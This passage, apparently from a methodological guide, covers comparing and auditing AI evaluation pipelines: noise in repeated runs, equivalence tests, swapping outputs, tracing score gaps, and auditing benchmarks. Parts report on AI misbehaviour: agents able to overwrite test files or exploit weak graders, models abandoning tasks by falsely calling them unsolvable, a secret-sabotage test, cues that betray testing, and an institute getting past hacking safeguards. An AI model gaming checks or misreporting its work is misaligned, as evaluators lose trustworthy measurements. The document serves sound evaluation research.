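Eight runs of the existing questions, or 1,584 answers per pipeline, can therefore give as precise a comparison as 3,100 separate questions. The teams may need more runs if the statistical model is wrong, and would need 16 in the worst case, where the model under test has a 77% chance of answering each question correctly. Sixteen runs is still normal for GPQA Diamond, since Epoch AI says that evaluators usually average 8 to 32 runs on tests of this kind. Repeating runs is much harder for agent evaluations. At the price ARC Prize paid for its single GPT-6 Astra run, eight runs would cost over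 $200,000 per pipeline.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to reduce the noise, unless the evaluation is meant to measure the model at that temperature, because it changes the model's behaviour. It also wouldn't remove all the noise, as the network notes that outputs can vary even at 0, for instance because of how a host groups requests.

The formula also assumes that chance affects each item separately, which is false if a temporary problem with the host affects an entire run. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses a null test that compares two samples from the same model, which should show no difference. Each team can do the same by comparing its own runs from different days. If the first pipeline's results regularly differ by 4 points between days, that variation is enough to explain a 4-point gap between the pipelines.

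### Testing for agreement

When Epoch AI compared prompts and temperatures, gpt-oss's scores ranged from 74% to 80%. This spread was not statistically significant, and scores varied by about as much when Epoch AI kept to one implementation. However, a real effect of a few points could easily have gone undetected, so the comparison doesn't show that prompts and temperatures have no effect.

An equivalence test requires evidence that the pipelines agree. It starts by assuming that the true difference D is at least as large as the tolerance δ in one direction or the other, and the data must rule out both D ≤ −δ and D ≥ δ. With a 5% error rate for each direction, the pipelines count as agreeing only if the whole 90% confidence interval (the observed difference plus or minus 1.645 standard errors) lies between −δ and δ.

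With eight runs of each pipeline, the interval extends about 1.7 points either side of the observed difference. To show agreement within a tolerance of 3 points, the two averages therefore have to be within about 1.3 points of each other. Two sound pipelines would pass about 77% of the time, or 83% with nine runs each. With one run each, the interval extends 4.9 points either side, so even identical scores could not establish agreement within 3 points.

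Whether two results agree can depend on the tolerance, as it does in the GSM8K exercise. After debugging, the American team got 96.4% ± 0.5 and the British team 94.8% ± 0.6. If those are standard errors, as the size of GSM8K suggests, the 90% interval for the difference runs from 0.3 to 2.9 points. The whole interval fits within a tolerance of 3 points but not 2, so the results would agree only under the wider one. The published account doesn't give a tolerance.

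A difference can be statistically significant and still pass an equivalence test. In *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, four models did detectably better in one language, by up to 4.8 points, but all four passed with a tolerance of 10 points. Two pipelines compared with that tolerance could pass even if a fault shifted one pipeline's score by 6 points. If a difference is not significant and also fails the equivalence test, the teams don't know whether the pipelines agree and need more runs.

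### Comparing item by item

Two pipelines can produce the same total score and still disagree on many items. In the cybersecurity audit, changing the temperature and related settings for Primus-Merged on CyberMetric raised its score by 40 points, a net gain of 200 items out of 500. Berriche and colleagues report that 274 items changed, which means 237 went from wrong to right and 37 from right to wrong. If equal numbers had changed in each direction, the total score would have stayed the same.

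The basic tool is a table that sorts items by whether they pass in both pipelines, only the first, only the second, or neither. *When One Step Is Enough* (2026) uses such a table for paired trials of robot-control software. If b of the n items pass only in the first pipeline and c only in the second, the difference in scores is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of about √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n. Suppose that in single runs on GPQA Diamond, 23 questions pass only in the first pipeline and 11 only in the second. The difference is 6.1 points with a standard error of 2.9, which is just significant. The formula for unmatched items gives a standard error of 4.4, which would make the same difference not significant.

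These comparisons work only if both teams label their items the same way. *The Deterministic Horizon* kept each item's outcome under each condition but did not link the outcomes across conditions, so its equivalence test used averages from three runs. Matched results on 5,000 items could have supported a much stronger test. Existing software such as *evalci* (2026) can do the calculations once the labels match.

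Repeated runs can identify individual questions that need attention. Suppose a question passes in all eight runs of one pipeline and fails in all eight of the other. If both pipelines had the same chance of passing it, the probability of a split in that direction would be at most 1 in 65,536 (0.5¹⁶). The chance of seeing any such split, in either direction, across 198 questions would still be below 1%, so a single one is worth investigating even when the totals agree.

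Comparing the two pipelines' results on groups of items can also reveal differences that don't show in the overall score. In a preliminary test of fine-tuned models, Kaplan found clear shifts in self-interest and in acceptance of human oversight, although the overall score across seven dimensions of behaviour did not change. It might be useful to group items by subject, answer format, or output length.

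### Exchanging outputs

Scores can differ because the pipelines drew different answers from the model or because they graded similar answers differently. To tell these causes apart, the teams exchange their stored outputs and run both graders on both sets. They must wait until both have recorded their own results, because a team could work out the other's score from its outputs.

The exchange produces four scores. In these invented examples, the first and last columns are the scores that the teams would have reported without it:

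| Cause | First outputs, first grader | First outputs, second grader | Second outputs, first grader | Second outputs, second grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 71% | 77% | 71% | 77% |
| Generation | 71% | 71% | 77% | 77% |
| Some of each | 71% | 74% | 74% | 77% |
| Graders that expect different formats | 77% | 62% | 60% | 77% |

The first three rows all have reported scores of 71% and 77%, so only the middle columns distinguish them. In the last row, the reported scores agree, but each grader works poorly on the other team's outputs. This can happen if one prompt asks for "Answer: C" and the other for a letter in brackets. Both reported scores may be correct, but both graders could fail on a model that ignores formatting instructions.

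Exchanging outputs is a form of re-scoring. Berriche and colleagues point out that re-scoring isolates the effect of the grader because the outputs stay the same. Graders that follow fixed rules have no sampling noise, so a disagreement over a single output is a real difference between them, and the teams don't need thousands of items to find a scoring error this way. A model used as a grader may give the same output a different score when run again, so it should score each output several times.

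Two careful teams could build different graders for one CTI-Bench task, because its prompt requires a severity code on the last line but the released grader takes the last code anywhere in the response. Berriche and colleagues compared the two rules on stored outputs. The rules gave different results in 30.4% of the cases where at least one of them found a code, and in 96.5% of such cases for Primus-Merged. If one team followed the prompt and the other followed the released grader, exchanging outputs would reveal the conflict without new queries to the model.

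For an agent evaluation, the teams need to exchange the final state of the environment as well as the transcript. A grader that checks a database or an output file can't score the run from the transcript alone.

### Decisions that depend on a threshold

When an evaluation informs a safety decision, the teams should report whether both results fall on the same side of the decision threshold, as well as whether they agree. Suppose a developer adds stronger safeguards once a model completes 50% of a set of hacking tasks. Scores of 48% and 51% differ by only 3 points but lead to different decisions, while 70% and 85% would both trigger the safeguards.

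A score just above or below the threshold doesn't establish which side the model's hacking ability is on, because the score's interval may extend to the other side. Part of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, since the developer wants to know about hacking ability in general and a different set might have been easier or harder. With 198 tasks, a single score of 48% has a 95% interval from about 41% to 55%. If the two pipelines' scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold, it is safer to act on the higher capability score until somebody explains the difference, because an unnecessary safeguard usually does less harm than a missing one. For a propensity or safeguard evaluation, the developer should act on the worse result.

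### Rare events

A tolerance in percentage points is of little use for rare behaviour. Kaplan gives the example of a misalignment rate that rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. Two pipelines reporting those rates would agree within a tolerance of 1 point, even though one rate is more than double the other. Each pipeline would need about 4,000 independent trials to detect that difference with 80% power.

Comparing the counts is better. If both pipelines run the same number of trials and have the same underlying rate, each event is equally likely to occur in either one. The chance that five events all fall in the same pipeline is 2 × 0.5⁵, or about 6%, and for six events it is about 3%. Even a split of five to none therefore does not show that the pipelines differ at the usual 5% level.

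Agreement is even less informative when both pipelines find no violations, since zero violations in 500 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. To test the graders, each team can add some unlabeled scripted violations to the outputs it sends to the other and see whether the other team's grader finds them.

The teams can also run both pipelines on a model they know behaves worse. Kaplan made such models by fine-tuning two small models on medical advice and varying how much of it was subtly harmful. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a version trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Two pipelines that both left reasoning on would have produced matching results and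 missed the problem.

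## Tracing a disagreement to its cause

When two pipelines disagree, exchanging stored outputs shows whether the gap comes from generation or scoring. Both involve many settings, and testing every one with new runs could cost more than the evaluation itself, so it makes sense to start with causes the teams can check in their existing records.

| Where to look | What it looks like in the data | Quickest check |
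|---|---|---|
| Model version and access route | Scores and output lengths differ on almost every kind of item | Compare version names, hosts and reasoning settings in the logs |
| Failed or truncated calls | Blank outputs, error messages, many outputs of the same length | Count them in each pipeline |
| Scoring | The same output gets different verdicts | Run both graders on the stored outputs |
| Item set and denominator | The gap disappears on the items that both pipelines counted | Recompute both scores on those items |
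| Prompt, tools and budget | Runs end at a limit, or the agent fumbles a tool | Change one setting at a time on a sample of items |
| Execution environment | A group of tasks fails in one pipeline with the same software error | Run a known correct solution in both environments |

The first four checks need no new queries to the model. Once the teams have a suspected cause, they should change only that and see how much of the gap closes. If the pipelines score 71% and 77%, and raising an output limit brings the lower score to 74%, something else accounts for the other 3 points.

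### Model version and access route

In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-1, and 88% with more computing power. The o3 that OpenAI released the following April scored 41% and 53% at two reasoning settings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model, so the scores didn't need correcting but did need to be labeled by model.

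The reasoning setting can cause the same confusion. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra first listed the older GPT-5.6 Sol at 5.5% on an internal version of ExploitBench, then at 11.5%. OpenAI said it was considering a return to 5.5% because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. An outside team using the best setting on sale could have measured 5.5% correctly and still appeared to have missed half of the model's ability. Other scores on the page also changed within about a day, so a team trying to reproduce a result should save a dated copy of it.

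The format of the requests sent to a model can affect its score. Epoch AI notes that the developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and the standard one that most hosts imitate. The standard interface lets one program call many models, but it may leave out features that a particular model needs.

### Failed and truncated calls

Epoch AI tested how much the host matters by running several models with downloadable weights on GPQA Diamond through different providers, keeping everything else the same. It averaged four runs, retried each failed request up to three times and counted any remaining failures as wrong answers. Scores differed between providers for every model, and the stored responses showed several reasons:

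- Some providers rejected requests because too many had arrived at once, which lowered their scores substantially.
- Others returned blank or broken-off answers before the model had reached its output limit.
- Three providers enforced a lower limit than they advertised. The open model gpt-oss-120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for this test, and some hosts don't allow that many.
- A few requests timed out after ten minutes, and occasionally a model repeated itself until it ran out of tokens.
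- One route to gpt-oss lost the reasoning setting, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

The lost setting is the hardest of these to notice because every answer is still complete and readable. Comparing the average number of tokens per answer at each effort level should reveal it. Providers also handled a recent model, GLM-4.6, noticeably worse than an established one, which is a problem for evaluators who want to test models soon after release.

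Epoch AI dropped the providers whose limits were too low. It counted failures as wrong answers only to measure the effect of the provider. It normally clears the errors before publishing scores.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a results page for a set of very hard mathematics problems, gives Grok 4 a score of 2% on 48 problems, but 8 of the 48 had network errors or timeouts. If Grok 4 had solved all eight, its score would have been about 19%. The same calculation is a quick check on any suspected serving fault. When failures count as wrong answers, they can't lower a score by more than their share of the items, so failures on 1% of items can't explain a 6-point gap.

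### Scoring

In 2023, users of a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored well below the figures in Meta's own paper on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares three programs for running the test: the original code from Berkeley, Stanford's HELM, and a library from the non-profit EleutherAI, which the leaderboard used. Here are four of the eight models tested:

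| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI's library |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

The programs used the same questions with small differences in wording, but they counted different things as the model's answer. The original code took whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gave the highest probability. HELM had the model generate its next token and gave credit only if that token was the right letter. EleutherAI's library compared the probabilities of the full answers, including both the letter and the text.

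LLaMA-65B beat Falcon-40B by about 8 points with the original code and lost to it by about 4 with EleutherAI's. The strong models scored lower with EleutherAI's code, while the weak GPT-NeoX-20B rose from roughly the level of guessing to 33.3%. A bug that loses answers can only lower scores, so it would not explain that rise. When strong models' scores fall and weak models' scores rise, the pipelines are probably measuring different skills. Here, a weak model might recognise the text of a correct answer without being able to match it to its letter.

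Contributors to EleutherAI's library rewrote its MMLU test to work like the original. The scores then matched, and Hugging Face began updating the whole leaderboard. Because Hugging Face had compared complete programs, it couldn't say how much of the earlier gap came from the scoring method and how much from the wording of the prompts.

### Items and denominators

Next, the teams can recompute both scores on the items that both pipelines counted. If this closes the gap, the cause is in the item lists or the treatment of missing answers. If the item-level results match but the totals don't, the cause is aggregation. Another user of the Hugging Face leaderboard, ykoreeda (2023), found in *MMLU reproducibility issue* that averaging the subject scores did not give the published total. A maintainer replied that the leaderboard processed the results with its own code after each run. Anyone relying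 on the published command would not have had that code.

A faulty problem takes more work to correct than a faulty grader. In January 2026, Epoch AI found errors affecting two problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. For one, the grader had rejected right answers, so Epoch AI re-scored the stored solutions, and five model configurations gained credit. For the other, the problem statement was wrong, which made the stored answers useless, so Epoch AI had to run the corrected problem on every model that had scored over 10%.

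### Prompt, tools and budget

The best-known disagreement over FrontierMath was about o3's score. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 could solve over 25% of the problems. In April 2025, Epoch AI, which built the test, got about 10% for the released model. Dataconomy (2025) reports that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had said the 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", and that OpenAI's published results also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's.

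Several differences could explain the gap between OpenAI's and Epoch AI's results. OpenAI may have used more computing power and a better harness, and the model it released was not the one it had tested in December. The two tests also used different sets of problems, with 180 in OpenAI's and 290 in Epoch AI's.

The difference in problem sets probably doesn't explain the gap by itself. A score of 25% on OpenAI's 180 problems means 45 solved. Epoch AI's set of 290 left out 10 public problems. If it included OpenAI's other 170, a model that solved those 45 would solve at least 35 of the 290, or 12%, even if it failed every newer problem. Epoch AI's 10% is within the noise of that minimum, but o3 would have had to do extremely badly on the newer problems for this to explain the score.

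Results for an earlier model, o3-mini, showed a similar gap. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* compares OpenAI's score of over 32%, for a version with a programming tool, with Epoch AI's 11%. OpenAI's score on the hardest problems was almost as high, at over 28%, while Epoch AI found that o3-mini did much better on the easiest problems than on the rest. A more generous budget or harness at OpenAI could explain this difference, because easy problems fit within almost any limit. Epoch AI said it did not fully know OpenAI's methods.

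Both o3 scores may be right for the model and settings they describe. To separate the causes, someone would have to run the same version of o3 on the same problems, changing only the budget, then only the harness. Epoch AI later raised its token budget tenfold, in November 2025, because models were increasingly reaching the limit.

Missing prompts can prevent evaluators from even starting to trace a disagreement. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) cites an outside team that measured 65.22% for a Gemini model on MMLU, compared with 71.8% in Google's paper. It says developers often describe their prompts too briefly for anyone to recreate them.

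The effect of a harness was clearer on CORE-Bench, which gives an agent the code and data from a scientific paper and asks it to reproduce some of the paper's results. A Princeton team tested Claude Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent, the team's own harness, and reported 42%. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then told the team that the model did far better in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The team checked his results and got 78% with Claude Code, as it explains in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

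A larger budget doesn't seem to have caused the improvement. Princeton HAL's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists a cost of $168.99 for the CORE-Agent run, while Princeton HAL's *Claude Code* lists $87.16 for the better run with Claude Code. These figures are rough because they ignore discounts for repeated input. Switching to Claude Code also raised Sonnet 4.5's score from 44% to 62%, but lowered Opus 4.1's from 51% to 42%. The team didn't know why. Perhaps the newer Claude models were better tuned to Claude Code, or perhaps CORE-Agent's detailed instructions helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones.

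Grading errors also lowered the score, so changing the harness only partly corrected it. The graders accepted answers within an interval calculated from three manual runs of each paper's code. When all three runs gave exactly the same number, the interval had no width, and a correct answer could be marked wrong because of a tiny rounding difference. Other tasks had more than one reasonable interpretation, but the grader accepted only one. The team read Opus 4.5's answers to eight tasks and marked them correct, and removed a ninth task because its dataset was no longer online. These changes raised the score to 95%.

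These grading errors were easy to miss when the best agents scored around 20%, because most failures were real. As agents improve, grading errors make up a larger share of the remaining failures. A team comparing pipelines on a strong model should read nearly all the failed transcripts, including those for items that fail in both pipelines.

### Execution environment

The environment comes last because comparing two environments takes the most work. Faults in an environment often affect related tasks together, such as every task that uses one programming library. OpenAI found that in SWE-bench, which tests models on repairing real software, the operating system or Python version could cause some tests to fail even when the repair was correct. Running a known correct repair in both environments reveals such failures without running the model.

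In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness, environments and token limits together for a later version of this test, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores improved significantly. Changing everything at once was a sensible way to get better scores, but comparing the results with earlier ones can't show which change mattered.

Some environment faults appear only at scale. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes an outside test of many models, all run with one harness on a harder set of repair tasks. The team found several problems in the evaluation framework during its first large runs and contributed the fixes to the public version.

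### Error, open choice or chance

Finding the setting that caused a gap doesn't settle whether anyone made a mistake. A pipeline has an error if it breaks the specification or does something its builders would reject once they saw it. CORE-Bench's zero-width intervals were errors, since nobody meant to fail an agent over a rounding difference. If both teams can defend their reading of the specification, the disagreement comes from a choice the specification left open. They should then report both scores and add the missing sentence to the specification. The MMLU programs disagreed in this way if the aim was to measure knowledge, but if Hugging Face wanted scores comparable with those in Meta's paper, its leaderboard used the wrong method.

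Chance is easier to recognise when the teams repeat their runs, because the items on which the pipelines disagree change from run to run. METR's move from Vivaria to Inspect shows why it helps to separate chance from other causes. METR's estimates, called time horizons, give the length of task (measured by how long it takes a skilled person) that a model completes half the time. With the new framework and the expanded task set, o3's published horizon rose from 94 to 121 minutes. METR (2026) also ran separate comparisons for o3 that isolate the two changes:

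| | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| New tasks | 116 minutes | 119 minutes |

The new tasks raised the estimate under both frameworks. Moving to Inspect lowered the estimate on the old tasks and made almost no difference on the new ones, so METR couldn't correct for the change of framework by subtracting a fixed amount.

METR compared five models on the old tasks, matching the results task by task, and found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria. METR attributes this to Vivaria's harness, including its prompts, which it says suited these two models slightly better. If so, the difference comes from an open choice rather than an error, though METR didn't test the prompts and tools separately.

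The differences on individual tasks look more like chance, with only 3 tasks differing significantly between the frameworks. Even if the frameworks were identical, testing all 170 old tasks at the usual 5% level would produce about eight or nine such results, although METR's method was stricter. METR examined the outliers and found no systematic difference. Overall, though, 51 tasks had higher scores under Vivaria and 31 under Inspect, a split that chance would produce less than 4% of the time. METR thinks GPT-4o and o3 probably explain this too.

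METR then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models with the new tasks and framework. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and one GPT-4 version's fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. According to METR, most of these changes came from the tasks and random variation. The new measurements lowered the estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones, which shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about 20%, from 165 to 131 days.

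### Why neither the majority nor the developer is automatically right

If three pipelines score 77%, 77% and 71%, the two that agree may share code, so their agreement doesn't prove that the third is at fault. In the MMLU case, Meta's published score supported the original program, but Meta had adapted that program for its own tests, so the two scores were not independent. On CORE-Bench, Opus 4.5 scored 42% and 33% with Princeton's two older harnesses and 78% with Claude Code. The outlier, 78%, was the best estimate of what the model could do.

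Separately built pipelines can also all be wrong in the same way. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, changed 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. Two pipelines using the old problems and answers would have shared many of these errors. Several models had correctly solved one public problem as written, but the problem contained a mistake.

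The developer usually knows best how to run its own model, and MiniMax's interface and Carlini's discovery are good reasons to ask for its advice. But the developer also has an interest in the result. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* discloses that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems, owns them, and has the solutions to all but 50. In 2025, Meta denied inflating its Llama 4 scores by testing an internal version of the model. Forlini reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results.

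The teams can usually settle a disagreement by examining individual outputs. Someone outside both teams can read a few that received different verdicts and judge them against the specification, without knowing which pipeline gave which verdict. If the specification doesn't decide a case, neither pipeline is wrong about it.

### The 2025 safety tests by OpenAI and Anthropic

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their own safety tests on the other's public models. One of OpenAI's tests measured how well models resist attempts to obtain harmful answers. An automatic grader scored Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 slightly lower than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) checked a large selection of the failures by hand and concluded that most of the difference came from grader errors.

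The grader handled blunt refusals well but often failed models that declined more subtly. For example, when a user wanted help unlawfully excluding certain tenants, Opus 4 listed lawful criteria for choosing tenants and explained the rules against discrimination. The grader marked this as a failure. It made such mistakes with every model, but more often with the two Claude models, so its errors didn't cancel out in the comparison.

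OpenAI's scoring method probably magnified the effect of grading errors, because it used only the tenth of attempts that the grader rated most harmful. Suppose a model always behaves safely, but the grader wrongly rates 5% of its outputs as completely harmful. The model's average safety score would be 0.95 out of 1 over all outputs but 0.5 over the worst-rated tenth, because half of that tenth would be wrongly graded.

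OpenAI's conclusion seems right, but it rests on reading outputs that the grader failed, which can only reveal cases where the grader was too harsh. Correcting the scores fairly would also require reading a sample of the outputs that passed. However, OpenAI found that grader errors could not explain the lower scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in a simple text-based harness built for Claude. The harness didn't preserve the models' reasoning between turns, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes in using tools in about 6% of all transcripts. A separate test of secret sabotage used the tool interfaces built into each company's service, but it also lost the reasoning between turns. The Claude models succeeded more often than OpenAI's, and Bowman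 and colleagues attribute most of the difference to how well the models could use tools under that limitation. An agent that struggles with its tools can look safer than it is, because it also fails at harmful tasks.

OpenAI and Anthropic tested the same models, but the exercise was not an independent reproduction. They used different items and graders, so no two scores measured the same thing. Some of the tests also targeted weaknesses already known in the tester's own models, which makes even the rankings hard to compare. Both companies said they weren't aiming for exact comparisons. For a reproduction, OpenAI could have given Anthropic the specification and items for the harmful-request test, and Anthropic could have built its own pipeline. Even if Anthropic had only graded OpenAI's stored outputs, it would probably have found the problem with subtle refusals.

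In a later outside test that came closer, according to OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse for hacking with harmful requests that OpenAI supplied, and found a way past the safeguards that worked across those requests. The institute was looking for any way past them. Such a search can disprove a claim that safeguards hold, but it doesn't measure how often they fail. The same OpenAI guidance leaves open how outsiders should evaluate propensities.

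Some published results come with too little detail for an outside team to start tracing a disagreement. OpenAI's launch page gave GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, as 4.2%, then 2%, then 4.2% again. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that the system card has barely any details about this test and omits the number of items. Without the item count, nobody outside can judge whether chance could explain the difference. Two pipelines would each need about 970 independent items to have an 80% chance of telling a 2% rate from a 4.2% rate.

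## Auditing evaluation code and transcripts

A code audit, the main alternative to writing a second pipeline, includes reading a benchmark's problems and answers. Reviewers who did this with help from AI found fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems, without first needing two pipelines to disagree.

### From one item to a sample of transcripts

The auditors first identify the exact version of the code, libraries and test items used to produce the published score, and the transcripts from that run. If they inspect a later version, they may approve a score that came from faulty code somebody has since repaired.

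Next, the auditors trace one item from start to finish. Suppose the evaluation has 200 gas-law tasks, which the model attempts at a terminal. An auditor picks a task and looks at the stored data from each stage, not just the code that should have produced it. They compare the text the model received with the task's original wording, read each command and its result, open the output file, work out the pressure by hand and check the grader's verdict. Then they recalculate the overall score from the 200 verdicts. Ideally, they trace at least one pass, one failure and one server error, because the code probably handles them differently.

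Evaluation data can contain information that nobody meant to include. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) mentions an example from AgentHarm, a test of whether agents will carry out harmful tasks. Researchers discovered only later that the test's error messages included a file path containing the word "benchmark", which gave the model a clue that it was being tested.

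The auditors then match each sentence in the specification to the code that carries it out, and each number or condition in the code to the sentence that justifies it. The second check is easier to forget, but it reveals choices that nobody wrote down. For example, the gas-law specification allows three retries after a server error. If the code retries after any error and counts an unreadable output file as an error, a model that should have failed gets three more attempts.

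The auditors test the grader by writing down the verdicts they expect for some awkward outputs, then running the grader on those outputs. For the gas-law tasks, these could include "1.5 atm", "1,5", the same pressure in pascals, two different numbers, and answers that are 0.9% and 1.1% too high. If a grader searches for the right answer inside a longer reply, Zhu and colleagues recommend checking that it doesn't give credit for "not C" or a list of every option. The builders may have run similar tests, so it makes sense to start with the cases they left out.

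Finally, the auditors read samples of both failures, which can reveal impossible tasks and overly strict graders, and successes, which can reveal lenient graders and cheating agents. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at runs that stopped near a limit, successes with suspiciously few steps, and models that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. The auditors also need a random sample, because a sample chosen for being suspicious can't show how common a problem is. They should judge each transcript before they see its score. They also need the agent's full instructions, since an action may be cheating under one set of rules and allowed under another.

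### Coding errors in results that reproduce

Nobody seems to have counted coding errors across a large set of AI evaluation pipelines, but social scientists have done something similar for published research. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur et al., 2026) examined 110 articles from journals that require authors to share their data and code. Independent teams reproduced the published results from the original materials for over 85% of the articles, but they also found coding errors in about 25% of the studies, not counting trivial problems such as missing packages or broken file paths.

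These figures show that a successful rerun doesn't guarantee correct code. Even if every article that failed to reproduce had a coding error, about 10% of all the articles would have reproduced successfully with one. Some teams found incorrectly defined variables or a different statistical model from the one in the article. In the worst cases, the data contained large numbers of duplicated observations, or the code mislabelled the main treatment for many or all observations.

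The 25% figure is probably an underestimate. Only about 30% of the articles came with raw data and the code that cleaned it, so reviewers would have had no way to find many of the errors at that stage. The time teams spent also varied widely (mean 13 days, standard deviation 24). But the sample wasn't random, and regression code differs from code that runs an agent, so the figure can't be applied to evaluation pipelines. One team ran the original code in a different version of the same software and got noticeably different estimates, which is a good reason to record library versions.

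Brodeur's group has also compared human-only, AI-assisted and AI-led teams in a large exercise, cited in *LLM-Assisted Replication for Quantitative Social Science* (2026). The exercise predates today's coding agents, so its results may be a poor guide to how well those agents would audit code.

### Flawed tasks and graders

Zhu and colleagues applied a checklist to ten popular agent benchmarks. In seven, an agent could pass without the ability being tested, or fail despite having it. Seven had graders whose verdicts didn't reliably match success, and all ten had weaknesses in how they reported results. The team then ran experiments to measure the effects of particular faults. The table includes CVE-Bench, a hacking test that some of the same researchers were developing and used as a case study:

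| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (building software features) | The agent can overwrite the test files, even though they are in a password-protected archive | An agent can score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | The tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | Measured correctness about 31 points too high |
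| OSWorld (using a computer) | Websites changed, which broke 13 of the 46 browser tasks | One agent's score on those 46 tasks 28 points too low |
| CVE-Bench | The grader looked for a command in the database log without checking whether it had run | Success rate 32.5 points too high |

The SWE-Lancer figure is what a cheating agent could score, and doesn't mean any published result was wrong by that much. CVE-Bench had a second fault, which the team noticed because agents kept succeeding at one type of attack in trial runs. The attack was supposed to make a web application contact a forbidden server, but the agents could contact the server themselves. Blocking this direct access lowered their success rate by 10%.

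Tasks that have passed an audit can still be faulty. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 software-repair problems and keeping 500. A repair passes if it satisfies hidden tests. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a second audit, of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every issue they flagged. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

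In 49 of these problems, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the task, so a working repair that used another name would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for features missing from the description. One task described a single bug, but its tests covered three. The other seven problems had miscellaneous faults.

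At least 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems (16.4%) are faulty. If no model could solve any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, only slightly above the best score at the time, 80.9%. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the task didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning mentioned the software release that had introduced it. The model had apparently learned about the parameter during training, which the score alone could not have shown.

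OpenAI's audit started from failures, so it was poorly suited to finding tests that accept incorrect repairs. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that agents could pass 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks without a correct repair.

### What automated scanners add

A large agent evaluation can produce more transcripts than anyone has time to read, so auditors can use scanners, which are programs that search transcripts for a pattern. Simple scanners look for fixed text, such as "command not found", and others use a language model to check whether a particular event happened.

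After a model did unexpectedly badly on a set of hacking tasks, Dubois and colleagues read some of the transcripts and found that the model sometimes refused to continue. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few cases but missed refusals that were worded differently. The team therefore built a scanner that used a language model to sort the transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to complete refusal. In early trials, the scanner sometimes started doing the hacking task instead of grading the transcript, so the team made its instructions clearer.

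A scanner needs validation because its mistakes can be as systematic as a grader's. After running it, its builders should choose transcripts from every category it uses and have people label them without seeing its verdicts. Comparing the labels with the verdicts gives the scanner's precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) and recall (the share of real cases it flags). To estimate recall, people also have to read transcripts the scanner did not flag.

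Suppose a scanner flags 40 of 1,000 transcripts for cheating, and reviewers confirm 36, so its precision is 90%. The reviewers then read 100 of the other 960 at random and find two more cases, which suggests that the scanner missed about 19 in total and that its recall is about 65% (36 out of 55). Even if the reviewers had found none in that sample, the scanner could still have missed up to about 28.

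The refusal scanner agreed with a researcher's labels 99% of the time across the four categories. But when the team reviewed the results, they found that some models had abandoned tasks by claiming they were unsolvable, so they widened the definition of refusal to include this. They then tested the revised scanner on the same validation set. A fresh set of transcripts would have been a better test, because the old ones had helped shape the new definition. Dubois and colleagues say the right sample size for validating a scanner is still an open question.

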